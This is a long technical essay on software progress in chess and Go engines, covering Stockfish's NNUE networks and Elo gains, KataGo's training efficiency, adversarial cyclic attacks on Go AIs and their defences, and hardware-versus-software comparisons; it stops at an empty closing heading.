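Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a handwritten function. Its developers then added NNUE, a type of neural network invented for shogi programs. The name is the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse. Unlike the networks of AlphaZero and Leela, NNUE is small enough to run on an ordinary processor inside an alpha-beta search, and its design takes advantage of how little of the board changes with each move.

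The first version had 41,024 inputs for each player. Nearly every input represents one combination of that player's king square with the type and square of another piece. Each input has 256 weights, so the first layer has 10,502,144 weights, the figure given by Chess Programming Wiki. A position switches on at most 30 of these inputs, one for each piece other than the kings, and the first layer adds up their weights. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another switches on, so the engine updates the sum by subtracting 256 numbers and adding 256 others. It has to recalculate a player's whole sum only when that player's king moves. A few very small layers then turn the result into a score.

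When the developers later switched off this updating in a development version from August 2023, search speed dropped by 46 per cent and strength by 68 points. According to Stockfish's documentation, graphics cards would not help, because one evaluation takes less than a microsecond and alpha-beta search can't easily collect evaluations into the large batches that such cards need.

The first network's trainers had Stockfish evaluate millions of positions by searching to a moderate depth, and adjusted the network until the score it gave without searching approximated the search result, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes. As with AlphaGo Zero, the training examples came from the engine's own search, so they did not require a stronger player.

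In 60,000 ten-second games, the version with the network beat the version with the handwritten evaluation by 93 points, with a margin of error of 2, even though it searched only about half as many positions per second. Larry Kaufman reported in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020) that in his match Stockfish 12 ran at 76 per cent of its predecessor's speed but still searched slightly deeper. A more accurate evaluation probably identifies good moves earlier, so the search can skip more of the others.

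Stockfish 12 was released in September 2020. In the developers' test just before the release, which a poster copied into *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?*, it was 130 points ahead of Stockfish 11 after 49,862 games. Kaufman's independent matches gave it a lead of 116 points with one processor thread and 112 with four. These gains include more than seven months of ordinary improvements, because Stockfish 11 came out in January. Kaufman thought the lead over the last version without a neural network was under 100 points, which agrees with the developers' figure of 93.

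The network's advantage was smaller on powerful computers. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that Stockfish with the network, Leela and Stockfish 11 performed comparably in a 600-game tournament run by Chess.com. Extra draws on the faster hardware probably narrowed the gaps.

Networks continued to strengthen Stockfish after the 2020 jump. By mid-2023, when the developers deleted the handwritten evaluation, it was about 250 points weaker than the network. Later networks also learned much of what the developers had previously supplied separately. Endgame tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces, added about 16 points to each version from 6 to 11 when they covered six pieces, but 7 to 11 points to versions 12 to 14 and only 3 points to version 15.

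### Learning from Leela

Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, had a redesigned network and a new source of training data. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Leela's team supplied billions of positions, and Stockfish's network learned from Leela's evaluations of them. The Stockfish team called this data essential in the release notes for version 17 (2024). The team reports that version 18's networks used more than 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations, and version 19's used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

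Stockfish's evaluation function is catching up again, this time with another engine, Leela. Leela's networks judge a single position much better than NNUE can, but they are slow. Chess.com put Stockfish's speed in 2020 at about 500 times Leela's. Stockfish copies as much of Leela's judgement as fits in a small network, and its search makes up for what the network misses. Stockfish's championship wins show that copying has not limited it to Leela's strength.

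People still design the network's structure and use chess knowledge to choose its inputs, but they no longer specify how much a pawn or a safe king is worth. Version 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under attack, and version 19 added inputs that describe pairs of pawns. The release notes do not give separate figures for the gains from these inputs and the gains from better training examples.

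### Gains by release

The table's figures come from different tests. Those up to version 8 come from the independent round robin, and those for versions 9 and 10 come from the developers' matches of 40,000 one-minute games. The figure for version 14 comes from very fast matches with three sets of openings, and the rest come from the developers' release tests.

| Version | Released | Gain over previous version in the table | Conditions |
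|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | April 2013 | 16 (over 2.3.1) | one-minute games |
| 4 | August 2013 | 86 | one-minute games |
| DD | November 2013 | 64 | one-minute games |
| 5 | May 2014 | 57 | one-minute games |
| 6 | January 2015 | 67 | one-minute games |
| 7 | January 2016 | 82 | one-minute games |
| 8 | November 2016 | 90 | one-minute games |
| 9 | January 2018 | 69 | one-minute games |
| 10 | November 2018 | 66 | one-minute games |
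| 11 | January 2020 | 50 | release notes |
| 12 | September 2020 | 130 | developers' test |
| 13 | February 2021 | at least 35 | release notes |
| 14 | July 2021 | 67 to 77 | five-second games |
| 15 | April 2022 | 36 | release notes |
| 16 | June 2023 | up to 50 | release notes |
| 17 | September 2024 | up to 46 | release notes |
| 18 | January 2026 | up to 46 | release notes |
| 19 | mid-2026 | up to 44 | release notes |

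Version 3 lost seven games to version 4 by running out of time, which slightly distorts the gain for version 4. The developers reported gains of 50 points for version 6 and about 60 for version 7, both lower than the independent figures. Each main release's gain includes the gains from any smaller releases since the previous main one. Version 17.1, for example, accounted for up to 20 of the 46 points between versions 17 and 18, according to Stockfish's notes.

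The developers seem to wait for a fixed gain before releasing a new version, so we can learn little about the pace of improvement from the steady gains since version 16. In the forum thread *SF18 finally coming* (Uski, 2026), the tester Stefan Pohl wrote that, as far as he understood, a new main version had to be 100 normalized points ahead of the last one. A gain of 46 ordinary points means an average score of 56.6 per cent. If results are as spread out as in the one-minute test of May 2025, that is about 97 normalized points, which supports his account.

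Stockfish gained 39 points a year between versions 16 and 17, which were 14 months apart, and 33 points a year between versions 17 and 18, which were nearly 17 months apart. Version 19 followed after only five to seven months, and its gain works out to between 73 and 108 points a year, but one short interval is weak evidence of faster progress. On the independent list at Stefan Pohl Computer Chess, the best development version was only 9 points ahead of version 19 by late October, which is closer to the earlier pace.

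The gains in the table add up to about 1,100 points in some 13½ years, or 82 a year. The developers' notes for version 14 give a similar rate, with a gain of at least 400 points over version 7, or about 80 a year over five years. But *ELO progression measured by year*, which uses CCRL's independent ratings, lists version 8 at 3301 and version 14 at 3506, a gain of 205. The developers' figures imply at least 300 over the same period. Much of the difference comes from the opponents and openings the developers used in their tests.

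### Draws, unbalanced openings and game pairs

Top engines almost never lose from a balanced position. According to Stockfish's documentation, similar engines draw close to 100 per cent of their longer games. It gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This convincing victory is worth only 60 Elo points, but about 139 in normalized Elo.

To get fewer draws, testers now often start from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has a clear advantage. The stronger engine is more likely to win with the better side and draw with the worse one. To keep this fair, the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. An engine can score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points from each pair of games.

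Pairing also removes much of the noise. If White wins both games of a pair because the opening favoured White, the pair counts as a tie, whereas counting single games would record a win and a loss. In the ten-second test of May 2025, counting pairs halved the variance, so about half as many games gave the same precision. The reduction is small when the openings are nearly balanced. Laskos measured 9 to 12 per cent in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2019).

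Unbalanced openings greatly increase the Elo difference between engines. Stockfish's developers played version 17 against version 14 in one-minute games, with 71,680 games from unbalanced openings and as many from nearly balanced ones. Version 17 led by 164 points from the unbalanced openings and by 72 from the balanced ones. From the balanced openings, 62 per cent of the pairs of games were tied, but version 14 won only 131 of the 35,840 pairs. The developers also calculate a rating from the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, which ignores ties. It was 221 for the unbalanced openings and 205 for the balanced ones, so the engines' relative strength was nearly the same with both sets.

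The release notes often give the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, but that ratio alone does not determine the Elo gain. A poster in *Stockfish 12 is released today!* (2020) pointed this out about the claim that version 12 won at least ten times as many pairs as it lost. In single games, for example, an engine that wins 50, loses 5 and draws 45 is 168 Elo points ahead, while one that wins 10, loses 1 and draws 89 is only 31 ahead, though both win ten games for each loss.

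Longer games have not always reduced Elo differences. Moving from ten-second to one-minute games raised version 8's lead over version 7 from 96 to 100 points and version 9's lead over version 8 from 58 to 69, but lowered version 10's lead over version 9 from 71 to 66. This reduction became important once the engines were strong enough to draw most games from balanced openings. From the nearly balanced openings, version 17 led version 14 by 108 points in ten-second games and 72 in one-minute games.

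Progress may therefore have slowed despite the steady gains of 44 to 50 points since 2023. According to the release notes, Stockfish 15 won nine times as many pairs as it lost, and Stockfish 16 won up to 12 times as many. The ratio was up to 4.5 for version 17, four for version 18 and over three for version 19. The notes don't establish that test conditions were comparable. If they were, recent releases improved less than the Elo figures suggest, though version 19 also took less time to develop.

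### From Elo to speed

Compute-equivalent gain avoids some of these problems, because engines of equal strength still score level when most of their games are drawn. The developers claim in the Stockfish 17 notes that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two versions were released 38 months apart, so this would be an efficiency gain of at least 76 per cent a year, or a doubling at least every 15 months.

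Erdil and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Epoch AI, had no such direct comparison for every version, so they converted Elo to speed with a formula. An engine G points stronger counts as

exp(G/143)

times as efficient. Under this formula each doubling of speed is worth 99 points, and a sixfold speed-up should be worth 143 × ln 6, or 256 points. But the release gains for versions 15, 16 and 17 add up to only 132 points, which the formula converts to a speed-up of 2.5.

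The mismatch comes from the constant, which is based on the developers' tests of small speed-ups. In one-minute games, making the engine 4, 8 and 16 per cent faster added 5, 12 and 21 points. The developers summarised this as a rule of 1.43 points for each per cent, which they recommended for speed-ups below about 5 per cent. A speed-up of 1 per cent raises the natural logarithm of speed by about 0.01, so the rule amounts to 143 points per unit of the logarithm. In ten-second games the figure is 2.10 points for each per cent, which would make the constant 210. Erdil and colleagues applied the one-minute rule to the speed-ups of hundreds of per cent that accumulate over years.

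The developers' matches between versions 14 and 17 test that extension directly. They gave version 14 more and more time while version 17's time stayed the same.

| Version 17's time per game | Openings | Lead with equal time | Lead when version 14 has 4 times as much | Lead when version 14 has 8 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten seconds | unbalanced | 165 | 42 | −18 |
| ten seconds | nearly balanced | 108 | 11 | −15 |
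| one minute | unbalanced | 164 | 88 | 46 |
| one minute | nearly balanced | 72 | 19 | 7 |

In ten-second games, version 14 needed about six times as much time to draw level. In one-minute games, it was still behind with eight times as much, and the developers estimated that it would need about 16 times as much. The formula converts the one-minute leads of 164 and 72 points into speed-ups of only 3.1 and 1.7 times.

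Doubling the time gained version 14 far less than 99 points. In one-minute games from the nearly balanced openings, the first two doublings gained 26 points each and the third gained 12. Even from unbalanced openings, each doubling gained around 40. Extra time has also helped less as Stockfish has improved. In five-second games from unbalanced openings, 20 per cent more time gained about 39 points for versions 7 to 11 but only 25 for version 15.

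The break-even factor grows with thinking time because newer versions search more selectively. Version 14 examined 6 times as many positions as version 17 to reach a nominal depth of 30 turns from the starting position, and 24 times as many to reach a depth of 40. Nominal depth does not measure strength, since version 17 reaches it partly by skipping more moves, but the figures show that its advantage widens as both engines look further ahead. The efficiency gain therefore depends on thinking time. From version 14 to version 17 it was about 75 per cent a year at ten seconds per game and, if the estimated factor of 16 is right, 140 per cent a year at one minute.

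### Returns to research

Stockfish's record also makes it possible to ask how much progress the growing amount of testing bought. Erdil and colleagues used a model from growth economics,

growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) I^λ,

in which A is software efficiency, I is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much an increase in input speeds up progress immediately. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β.

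They measured I as the number of tests completed per day on Fishtest, averaged over 30 days, and calculated A from Elo gains with the formula above, which gave 255 data points. Their model allowed for random fluctuations and for occasional large jumps like the one in 2020. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

According to these estimates, doubling the number of tests would immediately speed up progress by 31 per cent, while each doubling of efficiency would slow it by 28 per cent if the number of tests stayed the same. To keep the pace steady, volunteers would have to supply about 2.3 times as many tests for each doubling of efficiency. An r below 1 means that doubling the research input eventually yields less than a doubling of efficiency, here a factor of 1.77. It also means that progress would keep slowing if research input grew only because of gains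 in efficiency, and in proportion to them.

A much simpler calculation, dividing the 55 per cent annual growth in efficiency by the 23 per cent annual growth in the number of tests, gives a very different r of about 2.4. This method assumes that efficiency and testing have settled into a steady relationship. Erdil and colleagues found that it can mislead when λ is small, because current progress then depends heavily on how many easy improvements remain from the past. Stockfish gained 213 points in Fishtest's first year and about 85 a year afterwards, which fits that explanation. The simple method attributes the faster early gains entirely to the growth in testing.

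The evidence that testing had any effect on progress is only moderate. A model with no such effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004), but when both models were fitted to the first 80 per cent of the data and used to predict the rest, the model with an effect did only slightly better. Other controls or a different model could overturn the result. The analysis also could not correct for reverse causation. Volunteers may lend more computers when Stockfish is improving quickly, in which case progress would also increase testing.

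Tests per day may also be the wrong input to count. Erdil and colleagues make the general point that research in neighbouring fields can contribute without being counted. This is a serious problem for Stockfish, because NNUE came from shogi and the recent training examples came from Leela, whose volunteers produced them with their own computing power.

The Elo conversion matters even more to whether r is below 1. If the constant in the formula were C instead of 143, every gain in the logarithm of efficiency would be multiplied by 143/C. The model would fit the data equally well with the same λ and a smaller β, and r would become 0.83 × 143/C. Any constant below about 118 would put r above 1. The 132 points and sixfold speed-up between versions 14 and 17 imply a constant of about 74, which would make r about 1.6. That constant suits only recent versions, because extra time was worth more to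 the older ones. A correct conversion would have to change over the years, and the estimate of r would probably be above 0.83 and possibly above 1. Even with the original constant, a value of 1 is little more than one standard error away.

### Rates before and after the crossing

Stockfish did not exist before chess engines surpassed human champions, so the earlier rate comes from the best chess software of 1997 to 2006.

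| Series | Period | Elo per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best chess software, before the crossing | 1997–2006 | 42 |
| Stockfish versions against one another | February 2013–February 2014 | 213 |
| Stockfish versions against one another | February 2014–February 2017 | 86 |
| Stockfish 8 to 11, developers' estimate | November 2016–January 2020 | 47 |
| Stockfish 11 to 13, developers' tests | January 2020–February 2021 | about 150 |
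| Stockfish 14 to 19, release notes | July 2021–mid-2026 | 44 |

The row for versions 8 to 11 uses a gain of 150 points, which was version 11's lead over the version that lost to AlphaZero, according to Stockfish's notes. The separate gains in the release table add up to 185 points, or 58 a year.

The 42 points a year before the crossing come from games between many different engines, while the later rates come from games between related versions, which exaggerate gains. Halving Stockfish's overall rate of 82 points a year to correct for this gives 41. The factor of two is only a rough estimate, so Stockfish's record supports a rate of about 40 to 50 points a year from the crossing to 2021, and about half that since. The gains from 2021 to 2024 were equivalent to increasing compute by at least 76 per cent a year.

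## KataGo and the open Go engines since 2017

DeepMind released neither AlphaGo Zero nor AlphaZero, so the evidence of later progress in Go comes from open engines, whose code and networks anyone can download and test.

Several groups rebuilt AlphaGo Zero from DeepMind's description. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) argues that the first AlphaGo had been hard to copy because few people could get enough master games, and that learning from self-play alone removed this obstacle. Zen's developers had adopted AlphaGo's methods in 2016, so the obstacle didn't stop everyone, but it probably did hold back volunteers. The Chinese company Tencent released PhoenixGo, which won a 2018 AI competition, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that it came with a trained network.

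### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Leela Zero, started by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, ran for several years on volunteers' GPUs. Bugs slowed the first 10 to 15 per cent of its training, and it later learned partly from games played by Facebook's stronger networks.

Facebook trained its own version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or roughly 74 GPU-years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, using 80,000 visits (passes of the tree search) per move. The 20–0 record supports a true winning rate of at least 83 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 280 rating points. ELF's final network was about 150 points stronger than the early version.

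### What KataGo changed

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, thought self-play wasted most of the computing power it used. His 2019 paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, described KataGo, which learns from self-play alone, like AlphaGo Zero, but learns more from each game.

One change was to vary the search effort from move to move. Training the value output takes many games, because each game gives only one result, while training the policy output takes deep searches for it to imitate. KataGo searched a quarter of the moves deeply, with 600 visits, and the others quickly, with 100. Only the deeply searched positions became training examples. This averaged 225 visits per move, so with the same computation KataGo could play 2.7 times as many games as with 600 visits on every move and still collect two-thirds as many deeply searched positions.

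Another change gave the network more to learn from each game. If a player loses because of a mistake in one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. KataGo's network therefore also predicts the final score and which player will own each point of the board, so training can correct its judgement of that corner directly. It predicts the opponent's next move as well.

Wu also gave the network some facts about each position, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones, which areas are unconditionally safe, and which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about ladders without being given this information.

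KataGo also uses global pooling, which feeds averages and maximums taken over the whole board into the network's convolutional layers, which otherwise work locally. Another change, forced playouts, makes the search spend a minimum number of visits on each move it tries. This minimum is the square root of 2 × P × N, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of visits so far. After 600 visits, a move with a probability of 1 per cent has had at least three or four. KataGo then removes these extra visits from the training example unless the move turned out well, so the network doesn't learn to suggest bad moves.

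Wu tested each change by training without it for about two days.

| Change removed | Rating points lost | Extra training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search effort | 87 | ×1.37 |
| Forced playouts and their removal from the examples | 53 | ×1.25 |
| Global pooling | 176 | ×1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | ×1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | ×1.65 |
| Facts about Go, and small shortcuts at the end of games | 161 | ×1.55 |

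The four changes that could work in any game contribute a factor of 3.6 and the two specific to Go a factor of 2.6, which multiply to about 9. Human knowledge of Go still helped, but a programmer supplied it as facts about the position rather than as examples of good play.

KataGo's main run in 2019 used about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. Its final network beat ELF's in 239 of 400 games at 1,600 visits per move, a lead of 69 Elo points, plus or minus 36. ELF had used the same model of GPU and a network of the same size, so the claimed fiftyfold reduction in computing is a fair comparison. Tests of KataGo's individual changes accounted for only about a ninefold reduction. Wu suspected that the tests understated the gains, since several changes were still becoming more useful when the tests ended, and that differences in engineering explained some of the rest. He lacked the resources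 to repeat ELF's run and check. He also claimed a tenfold reduction against Leela Zero, though he had to estimate Leela Zero's computing from incomplete data.

### From 27 GPUs to a public run

KataGo kept improving quickly from one training run to the next. A week-long run in February 2019 ended barely above human level, and the 19-day run overtook it after three and a half days. The next run began in December 2019 and overtook the 19-day run after 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs. It ended in June 2020 after 157 days of training, with a 40-block network rated 1,011 points above the final network of 2019 at equal visits. Part of that lead came from the network's larger size, which requires about twice as much computing per visit. A network from the same run with 20 blocks, the size used in 2019, was 737 points ahead.

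The rise was uneven. The 40-block network's rating stayed at about 1690 between day 117 and day 145, while the developers tried adding outside data with mixed results. They then reduced the size of the training steps, and the rating rose by 229 points in less than 12 days. A yearly gain estimated from a few months of such a run can therefore be far too high or too low.

In November 2020 KataGo's developers opened training to volunteers, continuing from the June network. One poster in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* (2020) reported that a month later a new network was rated 30 points higher than the last private one on an independent server, and hoped for a gain of a full handicap stone within a year. Wu, posting as lightvector in the same thread, warned against extrapolating such gains linearly, because ratings tend to grow with the logarithm of the training data.

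By April 2024 the volunteers had played 59.7 million training games, and by autumn 2026 they had played 106.3 million, according to KataGo's training page. That is about 18 million a year in both periods. The computing behind the networks grew faster, because larger networks cost more to run. The later estimates in the table come from Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

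| Date | Network | Training up to then, in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 20 blocks | 513 |
| June 2020 | 40 blocks | 6,730 |
| June 2022 | 40 blocks | 21,681 |
| May 2023 | 60 blocks | 25,888 |
| December 2023 | 18 blocks of a new design | 33,482 |
| May 2024 | 18 blocks of a new design | 41,511 |

The 18-block design was about as strong as the 60-block one and took roughly as much computation to run as the 40-block one. A 28-block version followed in May 2024. In August 2026 the project switched its self-play to transformers, which its developers call stronger and more efficient than all their earlier networks. They suspect that training problems are still limiting the transformers. Tseng and colleagues had trained a transformer for Go two years earlier and found it weaker than KataGo's convolutional networks for the same amount of computation, but they had only 563 GPU-days of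 computing time.

### Why KataGo's ratings can't be compared with AlphaGo's

KataGo publishes a rating curve for its public training run, based on more than two million games between its networks. One early network was rated 13,227, while AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The two ratings can't be compared directly, because KataGo's scale sets zero at random play and DeepMind's was tied to human players.

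Wu pointed out that large differences on KataGo's own scale are sums of many small ones. In practice, a gap of 1,150 points means that one network beats a second by three to one, the second beats a third by three to one, and so on through six steps. In theory, the strongest network should win about 750 games for each one it loses to the weakest. The curve also compares networks at equal visits, which favours large, slow networks. The developers estimate that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 points.

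Nobody has published a match between KataGo and AlphaGo Zero, but Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength against humans indirectly. They assumed that the ELF version that beat the professionals, at 80,000 visits, would win 90 per cent of its games against the best human, then rated 3845. They added ELF's later gains and played KataGo's June 2022 network against an older KataGo network about as strong as ELF. This put the 2022 network at about 4500 with only 512 visits per move. Extending the estimate to 80,000 visits gives KataGo a lead of about 1,700 points over the best human, compared with just over 1,500 for AlphaGo Zero. The comparison is too rough to show which is stronger. KataGo's lead would be about 100 points smaller if ELF were assumed to win 83 per cent of its games, and about 400 points larger at 99 per cent.

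Wang and colleagues also tried to rate a copy of AlphaZero that searched 800 visits per move. Its rating was 3174, 3419 or 3813, depending on which weak program they used as the link to human players. The lowest figure would put it among the top 300 humans, and the highest would put it close to the best.

### The cyclic attack

All these ratings come from games against opponents trying to play good Go. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program to beat one particular KataGo network. This adversary could query the network on any position but could not see its weights. It played against a frozen copy, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. As the adversary improved, the team gave KataGo newer networks and more search.

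The first attack exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while KataGo was still behind under the rules in use. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, but only 15 per cent when KataGo used eight visits. A simple rule about passing stopped the attack completely.

The team then trained a new adversary against the corrected KataGo and found a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before the adversary captures the ring, often until one move before.

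This cyclic attack won all 1,000 games against the June 2022 network playing without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at 4,096 visits, where the network plays far above human level. The attack still won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about a tenth of what KataGo had used by then but more than four times what KataGo's whole 2019 run used. People could use the attack without that computing power. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on the KGS server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine handicap stones, as well as KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other people repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo and Tencent's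 FineArt.

AlphaGo Zero's successors probably had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues describe how another team trained an adversary that won 65 per cent of its games against a copy of AlphaZero searching 800 visits.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from cyclic positions. They had used a similar method in 2019 to study a famously difficult Go problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that people chose the starting positions but did not tell KataGo the best moves. The new training worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at only 32 visits.

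The protection did not extend to new adversaries. Tseng and colleagues tested the later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. For the second, they used their transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn only a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. The table gives the results of the strongest cyclic adversary they trained against each network.

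| Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search | Adversary's training compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (June 2022) | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| Cyclic positions for five months | 47% | 18% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| Cyclic positions for one year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| Cyclic positions for 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |
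| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits | 26% |
| Transformer | no data | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

Another year of training on cyclic positions did not solve the problem. Each network faced a different adversary, though, so the rising figures don't show that the defence got worse. A separate attack that didn't use a ring won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions barred it from recapturing.

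The nine rounds of attack and defence also weakened the network in ordinary play. The original, undefended network won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one, a difference of about 115 rating points.

The transformer lost to the cyclic attack even though its design differs from KataGo's. It lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had not trained against it. That makes the local test an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters the strange positions that would expose a shared mistake. They did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, but their result gives no reason to assume that KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 removed the weakness.

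### What the attack means for ratings

No single Elo rating fits the adversary. Its 97.3 per cent score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above a program that is itself far above every professional, but its losses to human amateurs would put it thousands of points lower.

Extra search also helps KataGo much less against the adversary than its ratings suggest. Going from 4,096 to ten million visits is a little over 11 doublings, which should add almost 1,700 points at 150 points each. Against the adversary, KataGo's deficit shrank from about 620 points to 160, a gain of about 460. The longest searches used 1,024 parallel threads, which make each visit less useful. This may explain some of the shortfall, but probably not most of it.

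KataGo's ratings still predict its results against ordinary opponents well, and its progress on that measure is real. They do not measure how badly it can lose to an opponent that knows its weaknesses. KataGo gained more than 1,000 rating points between 2019 and 2022, but an amateur who knew how to exploit its weakness could still beat it. A rating pool made up of KataGo's own networks is especially unlikely to reveal such a weakness, because all the networks share it.

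### Rates since 2017

AlphaGo's published rating rose by about 1,020 points a year in the two years to October 2017. Tests by Wang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of KataGo's gain after 2020. If each doubling of search is worth 150 to 250 points, KataGo's 40-block network of June 2022 was 1,185 to 1,350 points stronger than its 2019 network at equal visits. The 40-block network of June 2020 was already 1,011 points stronger than the 2019 network, so the gain over the next two years was between 170 and 340 points.

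Since then the training data has grown by a factor of 2.25. If each doubling added as many points as it did from 2020 to 2022, the extra data would have added another 40 to 75 points a year up to autumn 2026, and better network designs would add to that.

The gap between AlphaGo Zero and the open engines is the largest unknown. AlphaGo Zero had a network twice as deep as ELF's, so it was probably at least as strong as ELF and the KataGo of 2019. The best Go programs gained up to 290 points a year from October 2017 to June 2022 if AlphaGo Zero was only that strong, and between 40 and 70 if it was as strong as the KataGo of June 2020.

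| Series | Period | Elo per year |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo versions | October 2015–October 2017 | 1,020 |
| KataGo, 20-block networks | June 2019–June 2020 | 740 |
| KataGo, 40-block networks | June 2020–June 2022 | 90 to 170 |
| AlphaGo Zero to KataGo | October 2017–June 2022 | 40 to 290 |
| KataGo, from extra data alone | June 2022–autumn 2026 | 40 to 75 |

According to published ratings, the top Go engines improved at least three times faster from 2015 to 2017 than in the years after. A cautious estimate from match results is 280 points a year from March 2016 to October 2017. That is close to the upper limit on yearly gains in the later period, so by this estimate the slowdown could be small.

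The computing needed to train an engine to a given strength fell quickly. Facebook's run took 74 GPU-years to reach ELF's level. KataGo's 2019 run reached it in 1.4 GPU-years, and the run that began that December took about one, 70 to 80 times less than Facebook's. Playing at that level also took less computing. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, KataGo's June 2022 network with 512 visits was slightly stronger than its 2019 network with 80,000, and needed almost 80 times less computing per move. Training ever stronger networks took more computing each year, and by May 2024 KataGo's training had used about 80 times as many GPU-days as the whole 2019 run.

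## How much came from hardware: old programs on new computers and the reverse

Chess and Go programs improved while computers were getting faster, so a rising rating alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better software and how much from faster hardware. Testers can separate the two by running a new program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one, and measuring how much computing power each program needs for the two to play equally well.

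### Designing a swap test

In July 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a careful test of this kind (*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*). He wanted to know how much progress came from better software, how much from bigger computers, and how much from software better adapted to bigger computers.

He proposed two matches. In one, the old engine plays on a computer from its own time, and the testers reduce the new engine's computing power until the match is even. The size of the reduction shows how much programs have improved at the task the old engine was written for. In the other, the new engine plays on a modern computer, and the testers increase the old engine's computing power until the match is even. The size of this increase also reflects the new engine's better use of a fast computer.

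A made-up example shows why the third component matters.

| | 1997 computer | 2021 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 engine | 2500 | 2800 |
| 2021 engine | 2900 | 3400 |

The total gain is 900 points. New software adds 400 points on the old computer, and the new computer adds 300 to the old engine. The remaining 200 appear only when both are new. Hardware contributed a third of the gain if those 200 points count as software, and more than half if they count as hardware.

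Christiano also wanted testers to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluations that took more computing than was available to the old engine's developers.

### New programs on old machines

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had Stockfish 8, released in 2016, play about 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and several older engines. He limited the number of positions it could examine, then worked out which historical computers could have examined that many. Stockfish 8 dropped to Kasparov's level of 2850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, reaches about 70 million. With 2016 software, a desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

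Hippke later moved the date from 1994 to 1997 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using measured speeds of Stockfish itself on old processors. Commercial programs on ordinary computers reached that level only around 2006, so the newer software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

The revised date of 1997 may be too late. By Hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 plays at a rating of 2850 when it examines roughly 80,000 positions per move. At three minutes per move, that is fewer than 500 positions a second, and he lists a 386 processor from 1989 at 1,000. The 1997 date fits an engine with only a few seconds per move. But Hippke did not reduce the engine's memory to what old machines had, and he noted that Stockfish had to be recompiled to run on the oldest processors.

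A separate experiment supports the figure of 80,000. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a tester who ran more than 110,000 games found that Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat Fruit, an older engine that the tester considered equal to a top human. Deep Blue examined about 36 billion positions in three minutes, some 400,000 times as many. The two counts are not directly comparable as measures of work, because Deep Blue's chips did in hardware what Stockfish does with ordinary instructions.

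Christiano then used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. He estimated that modern software could have won that event with about 50 times less computing power than Fritz had, and that modern hardware would have provided well over 1,000 times more. The software gain is between five and six doublings and the hardware gain is at least ten, so by this measure hardware accounts for almost two-thirds of the progress, or more.

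He pointed out that the answer changes if the target is the strength engines had in 2015. Old programs can hardly reach that strength however much computing power they get, so software then looks far more important.

### Old programs on new machines

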